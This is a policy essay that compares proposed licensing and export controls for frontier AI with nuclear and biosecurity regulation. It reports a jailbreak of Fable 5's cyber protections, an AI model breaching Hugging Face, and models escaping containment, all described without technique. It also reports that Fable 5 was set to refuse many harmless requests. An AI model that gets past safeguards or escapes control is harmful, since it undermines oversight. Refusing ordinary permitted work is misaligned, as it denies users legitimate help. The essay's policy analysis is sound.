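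Registration mostly controls who may hold a listed pathogen. It is less useful when an experiment might turn a mild or unlisted virus into a dangerous one, as the dispute over the H5N1 papers made plain. Successive administrations have therefore tried to review the experiments themselves:

- **2012:** Federal agencies began screening the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of dual-use experiment, meaning work with legitimate aims whose results could also cause harm.
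- **2014:** After accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped about 20 projects, some of which soon resumed.
- **2017:** The health department ended the pause. A committee would now review, before funding, any project likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen".
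- **2024:** The Biden administration combined the two systems in a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025.
- **2025:** On May 5, President Trump ordered a replacement and paused federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious.

The 2025 order gave officials 120 days to write the new research policy, and they missed the deadline. In the meantime, agencies had to interpret the order's broad definition themselves. That July the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies that the scientists involved considered harmless. The order also set a 90-day deadline for the synthetic DNA rules, which came out fifteen months late.

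Definitions have caused trouble throughout. The 2017 framework applied only if officials expected a project to produce a virus that would probably spread widely and make people seriously ill. The National Institutes of Health had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit whose partners in Wuhan were building hybrids of bat coronaviruses. Some of the hybrids made specially bred mice sicker than the original virus did. The agency had decided that the work did not need the extra review, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. Critics thought that uncertainty was a reason for the review. (The hybrids were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.)

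The grant also had a simpler condition, which required EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original. Scientists can measure growth, whereas the framework required them to predict what a new virus would do in people. The agency later accused EcoHealth of reporting late, which EcoHealth disputed, but their disagreement was about a measurable limit.

The 2017 committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. This may be because few projects were dangerous, or because officials read the definition so narrowly that risky ones never reached the committee. In 2023, Congress's auditors urged the department to explain its key phrase, "reasonably anticipated".

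Review rules attached to federal grants can also miss research funded with other money. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while the original strain killed all of them. Federal officials said they should have been told about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself, that federal grants had supported only some of the tools, and that local safety committees had approved it. Rules tied to grants would cover almost no frontier AI research, because the companies fund it themselves.

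### What RAND found in seven security programmes

Mitch and colleagues, the RAND team that suggested giving AI developers access to government vetting, interviewed 17 experts and studied seven American programmes that make companies meet security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a programme needs clear security requirements, a way of checking compliance, consequences for companies that don't comply, and an organisation with enough authority, money and skill. Where one of these elements was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

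They then rated four options for AI:

| Option | Developers covered | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | All that build high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
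| Voluntary cooperation | Those that take part | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would work much like a reactor licence. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier, and submit a security plan for approval. Government hackers would test the developer's defences, and the regulator could suspend operations. Requiring authorisation for federal use has the same weakness as attaching rules to research grants, because a developer can avoid the requirement by giving up government customers.

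The ratings are informed judgements. The RAND team admits that the available data could not show which existing programmes work best. This is a serious limitation, and more research probably would not easily remove it, since a plant that nobody attacks looks the same whether its security is good or bad. Government-enforced standards score highest because they would cover everyone and carry legal force. These are sensible reasons to expect more from them, but not evidence that they have stopped attackers.

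The chemical industry shows how such a programme can fail even when nearly everyone supports it. In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for plants holding chemicals that terrorists could steal or blow up. By the end of 2011 the department had not approved a single plant's security plan. The programme later improved and eventually covered about 3,200 sites. But Congress had only given it temporary authority, and the latest extension ran out on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected in the Senate, where a quick vote needs every senator's consent.

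Inspectors immediately lost the right to enter the plants. The department had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and checking about 300 names a day against the terrorist watchlist, and both stopped. Companies could choose to keep up their defences, but nobody could check whether they did. Two years later Congress had still not revived the programme.

Rasser's proposed emergency power over AI also has strict time limits, but they apply to individual orders, which is useful because officials have to justify each one again. An expiry date on the regulator itself is much riskier, because one senator may be able to close it just by objecting.

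### The June order and the bills in Congress

The federal system for reviewing AI models before release is voluntary for now. The White House order of June 2, 2026 provides for classified tests and up to 30 days of early access, but it does not create a licence. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where AI companies and operators of essential services can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The government had still not published its testing framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

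Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They think one of the new bills, which would require approval before release, would in effect only formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, companies already face something close to a licensing requirement, but without the published standards, hearing or deadlines that a reactor applicant gets.

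The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

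Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A verification organisation would also assess those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The government would license verification organisations instead of models. It could revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules through the ordinary public process that the June order avoids.

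The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. After OpenAI's model breached Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revised version. It also covers the risk from AI systems that build their own successors, and it sets a minimum that states may exceed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

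In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. The draft would give developers a legal "duty of care". According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block unsafe models, but the bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In early December, Hashim and colleagues did not include this bill among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted.

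The revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. MONITOR is the closest to reactor licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that one sponsor of the SAFE AI draft is Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had already offered her own AI bill in August.

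*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned November paper that proposes government-set hazard levels, also calls for resident federal examiners inside the leading companies, like those at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, but would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper would also make military contractors liable for the harm if they knowingly hide serious risks in AI systems, because existing legal protections for weapons makers may shield them. It does not propose a licence or specify what examiners could do if a company refused to fix a problem.

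In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei opposes a general pause because he believes authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

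None of these proposals is law, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that would handle such a bill, set out six principles for AI legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A bill now looks more likely to pass Congress than it did in the summer. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need either the president's backing or many Republican votes.

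### Can anyone write a safety case for a frontier model?

A reactor designer knows roughly how often pumps and valves fail, because the industry has used thousands of them for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI model will get out of its assigned computers or help someone build a weapon. Many people regard this lack of data as the main objection to licensing AI.

Testing alone cannot supply the figures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in a million requests therefore takes about 3 million tests with no failures. If customers send it 100 million requests a day, it could still fail 100 times a day. The real risk is higher, because attackers look for requests that work instead of sending them at random. Every copy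 of a model also has the same weights, so a trick that works on one will usually work on all of them, just as a shared faulty part can disable both pumps.

But regulators licensed reactors for about two decades without good accident probabilities. They relied at first on distance. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers used a rule of thumb for the empty zone around a reactor:

*radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)*

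A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so it would need about 17 miles on every side. Power companies wanted to build closer to their customers, and the agency came to accept a strong, airtight building around the reactor instead of the distance.

The first thorough American study of accident probabilities, published in 1975, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once every 20,000 reactor-years. More than 50 power reactors were already running in the country by then. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. Two months later, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the three best-known accidents, or about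 one every 4,000 reactor-years. This record suggests that reactor safety cases rested on less solid numbers than people now assume, though it isn't a fair test of the 1975 figure because it includes a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed.

So the lack of failure rates does not rule out licensing AI. But early nuclear regulators had a big advantage because they knew how much radioactive material a reactor held and could plan for a worst case in which most of it escaped. Nobody can put a similar limit on what a future model might do.

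The objection is also weaker against some kinds of containment than others. An inspector can check whether a company limits outgoing data, whether two people must approve access to the weights, and whether a team of hackers can steal them. An inspector can also check many of the barriers around a running model. Predicting how the model will behave with millions of users is much harder. A licence written today could reasonably set firm conditions for custody of the weights, somewhat looser ones for confinement of the running model, and mostly require testing and monitoring for the rest.

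Developers can also argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to carry out a dangerous task, even with expert help. This argument requires good tests of the model's abilities, but not failure rates. It no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough, which is when a licence matters most.

The objection applies more strongly to the July text of the FRONTIER Act than it would to a security licence. The text treats a model's protections as adequate if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion disaster, it would pass only if the probability of disaster were below 1%. One honest assessor might estimate 0.1% and another 5%, and neither could prove the other wrong. The core requirement of nuclear law avoids this calculation, because the Nuclear Regulatory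 Commission must ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost. An equally strict rule for AI might stop new frontier models altogether, or else officials would quietly interpret it loosely enough to allow them.

Reviews can also take too long. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained in June that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A review as long as NuScale's would outlast several generations of models. Regulators could partly solve this by licensing the developer and its data centres once, then reviewing only significant changes, as they do with operating reactors. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require a new risk assessment for a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights.

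### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Licensing costs weigh more on small companies than on big ones. NuScale says it spent $500 million on licensing. That would be 5% of the $10 billion in AI spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top group, but ten times the three-year revenue of a company that has just passed the bill's $50 million revenue threshold.

Suspicion is stronger because the largest companies are asking for rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework on the same day as the June order. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei design the remedy because Anthropic is winning the race he wants to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according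 to Axios. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Whether Amodei's waiting period would help Anthropic depends on which companies have to wait. If it applied only to the company with the strongest model, rivals could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. If every company had to wait when it reached the same level, the leader would keep its lead. A rule isn't wrong just because a company has an interest in it, but Congress should work out these effects itself before it copies the market leader's proposal.

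The FRONTIER Act exempts small developers, which answers much of the objection that regulation would burden them. But under the July text, a company that spent $900 million on AI over three years would not have to publish a safety plan, however dangerous its model. Biosafety rules, by contrast, do not exempt a tiny laboratory that wants to grow tuberculosis. The new under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them to keep up with cheaper training. A threshold based on tested abilities would cover dangerous models from small developers, though these companies would have to pay for the tests unless the government ran them.

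Large companies could also gain influence through the auditors. The July text forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial stake in each other, but the developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it. An auditor that wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Reactor owners also pay for their reviews, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns the reviewers, and an AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way.

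## Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown of two AI models

Congress had not created a licence for frontier models by June 2026, but the Commerce Department could already require one for exporting them. It used that power on two new Anthropic models, and both went offline worldwide for eighteen days. Governments designed export controls for goods that cross borders, but these models ran on Anthropic's servers and customers used them over the internet. Experience with nuclear and biological exports helps explain why officials had a power they could use so quickly.

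### Supplier lists for reactors and germs

An American company can sell a reactor only to a country that has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The buyer promises to use the reactor, its fuel and any plutonium it produces for peaceful purposes, to guard the material and to accept IAEA inspection. The buyer needs American consent before it enriches the uranium, extracts the plutonium or passes anything to a third country. If it tests a nuclear bomb, the United States can demand the return of the reactor and the material.

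Such conditions achieve little if another supplier sells without them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its first list covers equipment made for nuclear work, such as reactors and centrifuges. After inspectors found that Iraq had bought a great deal of unlisted machinery, the group added a second list in 1992, covering industrial goods that a weapons programme could also use. The group's rules are not legally binding, so each member has to enforce them through its own licensing law.

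The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used poison gas against Iran, and now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Its biological lists cover pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first.

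These lists can make weapons harder to build without stopping a determined state. In the 1980s, Iraq bought anthrax bacteria from an American culture collection with the Commerce Department's approval, because the group had not yet listed pathogens. When Switzerland refused to license large fermenters, Iraq took smaller ones from a veterinary laboratory and used them to produce anthrax.

### The Khan network

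Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around nuclear export controls for nearly thirty years. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and took Urenco's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed thousands of precise parts. Export control lists named complete centrifuges but few of their components, so European companies could sell many of them legally. In 1978 a British factory supplied inverters, which control the speed of the centrifuge motors. Britain restricted inverters only after a member of parliament asked about the order.

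Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. By then his network did not depend on factories in the main supplier countries. A company in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, machined centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai shipped them on. Libya ordered enough parts for 10,000 centrifuges. British and American intelligence officers had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying thousands of the parts diverted to Italy. Libya abandoned its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

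Export controls delayed Pakistan's attempt to build a bomb with plutonium. In 1978, under American pressure, France backed out of selling it a large plant for extracting plutonium, and Pakistan's first plutonium production reactor did not start until 1998. But Khan's centrifuges had probably produced enough enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

Governments tried to close the gap with "catch-all" rules. Under these rules, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or officials have told it, that the item will go to a weapons programme. US officials can do this by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

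### Licences, deemed exports and letters to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Exporters look up their product on a public control list, but whether they need a licence also depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A laptop can go almost anywhere without a licence, while an advanced AI chip needs one for China. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications.

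An export can also take place inside the United States. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled manufacturing process to an Iranian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Iran, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a U.S. citizen or permanent resident.

New controls on an emerging technology normally take time, because the law calls for public comment and consultation between departments. In November 2020, the bureau proposed controls on software for machines that assemble DNA, and it issued the final rule eleven months later. But an "is informed" letter takes effect at once and can stay secret. In August 2022, such letters stopped Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, from selling their best products to China without a licence. A public rule followed about six weeks later, so other companies could see what the government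 wanted.

### The brief listing of model weights, and the chip rules since

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the control list for the first time, as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

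In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government never enforced it. The repeal also deleted the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. No item on the list now specifically covers frontier model weights.

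Chip controls have loosened and tightened over the same period. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Officials have since approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved total is about thirty times the 29,000 chips in the earlier training example. But in July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

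The November 2026 rule is meant to close two gaps. Exporters need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller files reports. Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic, and sets the limit at 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the rate in that example, 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

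The limit is therefore strict for a single site, and the rule combines the chip counts of data centres that work as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected suppliers. Splitting a training run between them would be slow and awkward, but the chips could run finished models quite well.

### June 9 to July 1, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, to find and repair weaknesses in software.

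Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's protections. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Rasser, about 24 hours of urgent discussions followed.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. The licence requirement was the first export control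 aimed at particular AI models, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

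On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26. Named American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again, as could foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

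Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public, and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm was not a neutral observer, because it represented Legion. Legion dropped its case after access returned, and no court ruled on the order.

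### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government says it acted on a serious threat after Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. On this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it declined. Kessler later told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because the law does not require a review for this type of letter.

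Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and revealed little. It wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that a demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known software flaws. It called the order a misunderstanding. After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) showing that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could use a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

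Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not unusual. If a public Chinese model can produce the same code, blocking Fable 5 does little to keep that code from an attacker. But the tests do not fully settle how serious the bypass was. Someone who gets past a protection once, for a harmless result, may be able to do it again for a worse one. Anthropic says it had set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass only got through requests in that margin. The public evidence is not enough for anyone outside the company and the government to check this.

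According to Anthropic, researchers at the testing office tested both the original and the improved protections and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding would weaken the government's case, and the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it. But neither of Anthropic's June statements addresses Sacks's claim that the company refused an earlier request to fix or withdraw the model, which matters a good deal to whether the order was a last resort.

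The fix was modest compared with the shutdown. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses ordinary programming requests more often. Fable 5 could perhaps have stayed online for most users while Anthropic trained the filter, with the affected abilities switched off. The letter did not allow this because it covered all use of the model by foreigners.

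The administration's motives are also disputed. It was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Rasser thinks it is reasonable to suspect personal animosity but argues for reform regardless, because even a sound technical finding should go through a proper process.

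### Is using a model an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things officials could control under export law: a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running system.

| What officials control | Who would need permission | How well export law fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Foreign staff who can open the file, and recipients abroad | Well, because the file is the technology itself |
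| Outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Arguably, for particular dangerous answers |
| Access | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Poorly, unless using a model counts as receiving its technology |

A control on weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including people needed to repair the model. A control on outputs relies on the regulations' broad definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A working plan for a cyberattack might meet that definition, but everyday outputs such as recipes would not.

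Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models themselves. To apply that restriction to a foreigner inside the United States, the government needs to show that using a model is a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that a theoretical chance to obtain technology is not one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code.

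The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. If a rival can do this, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The essay counters that programmers can likewise sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished software, yet the regulations do not count giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

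The analogy works better as law than as engineering, because distillation is no longer a remote possibility. But distillation takes a great many exchanges, so a sensible rule against it would target huge or coordinated volumes of questions. The June order instead treated a Canadian student asking one question the same way as a Chinese laboratory asking millions.

The regulation that Lutnick cited was also an odd choice. It deals with military intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether the department had met that law's requirements for consultation and public notice.

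Rozenshtein thinks the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework, but doubts that it covers all remote use. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover them. In the November chip rule, the bureau avoided the problem by attaching the licence to the chips, which physically go abroad. It cannot do this for a model that stays in an American data centre.

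Other emergency powers also have problems. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", and Legion argued that this includes a model's answers. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February in a case where that doctrine was central. Congress has blocked most ordinary challenges to export controls, so one of the few claims Legion could bring was that officials had exceeded their legal powers. Legion might well have won, but a company that loses access can't wait months for a ruling.

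### A review agency with graded powers

Speed helped Khan's pursuers, who had to stop shipments before they arrived, and it could help against a dangerous model. The June order was fast, but nobody had published a standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on, no independent tester had confirmed the claim, and the letter offered no remedy short of a licence for every foreign user. Ten days earlier, in the June 2 executive order, President Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licence for AI models. The voluntary system is nonetheless backed by a threat, since Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

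Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a standard for scoring jailbreaks. It would rate each one on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials specific scores to debate. But companies would be grading flaws in their own products, so the government would need to run its own tests.

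Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, wants Congress to create an agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release and approve independent testers. When somebody reported an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. A full written decision would have to follow within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and companies could go to court.

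The agency would also have to match the remedy to the danger. For a narrow bypass, a company might only have to repair the model and monitor its use. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the agency could limit who used it and require better records. If users could get around the protections on a highly dangerous ability, the agency could impose temporary restrictions. It could reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

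Under these rules, officials would have had until Monday, June 15, to check Amazon's finding. If Anthropic's account is right, Anthropic would have had to add its filter and monitor the model, which is roughly what it did after eighteen days offline. If Sacks's account is right, the agency could have limited the model to trusted users, much as Lutnick did on June 26. Either way, Anthropic and its customers would have received a written reason.

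Seventy-two hours is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. This seems realistic for a reported bypass that testers can repeat, but much less so for a vague warning that a model may be dangerous. The testing office Rasser wants to build on also has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. IFP estimates that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

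Critics expect the industry to capture such an agency, or a president to use it against enemies. Rasser argues that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because Amazon privately took a complaint about a competitor to a cabinet secretary and officials decided the matter behind closed doors. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, so its motives are hard to guess. To protect the agency, Rasser suggests fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, several competing testers, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and funding from Congress instead of company fees.

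Rasser goes too far in claiming that the risk of capture would be strictly lower than it is now. An emergency letter affects one company on one occasion, while a permanent agency would review every major release and could quietly delay newcomers each time. The proposed protections would reduce that risk, and published decisions would at least let outsiders see a pattern. But one protection, having the agency expire unless Congress renews it, could backfire, since the chemical security programme ended that way.

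A new agency would not by itself prevent another letter like the one in June, because the Commerce Department would still have its export powers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that Congress should hold export directives to the same standards as other AI regulation. Otherwise, officials who found the agency too slow or too demanding could bypass it with another letter.

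## Reporting and responding to an escape

Nuclear and biosecurity regulators assume that containment will sometimes fail. They require prompt reports of failures, including many that harm nobody, and governments keep specialists ready to respond. AI companies had much looser duties in 2026, when their models began breaking into other organisations' computers.

### What laboratories and reactors must report

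An American laboratory must tell the government immediately if it discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for the material. A release means the agent has exposed a worker or got past the main barriers, such as a ventilated cabinet. After a theft or loss, the laboratory must also send a form within seven days, according to the federal rule as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

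In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses were due to poor record-keeping. After the releases, laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill.

The figures for 2018 were eight losses and 193 releases, according to a federal document published by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group. Unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of the 2024 reports, so the increase in releases does not necessarily mean that high-security laboratories became more careless. Unregistered laboratories include hospital laboratories that handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it.

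The figures also depend on honest reporting. Federal officials have worried that laboratories with no reports for years may be failing to report incidents. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent, and the university did not report it. The government found out a year later, after a campaign group asked for the university's records. The government suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid $1 million.

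American reactor operators have between 1 and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is, according to Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). They must report many faults that could have contributed to an accident, even if the faults caused no harm. In 2024 a Connecticut plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although the reactor was in no danger of melting.

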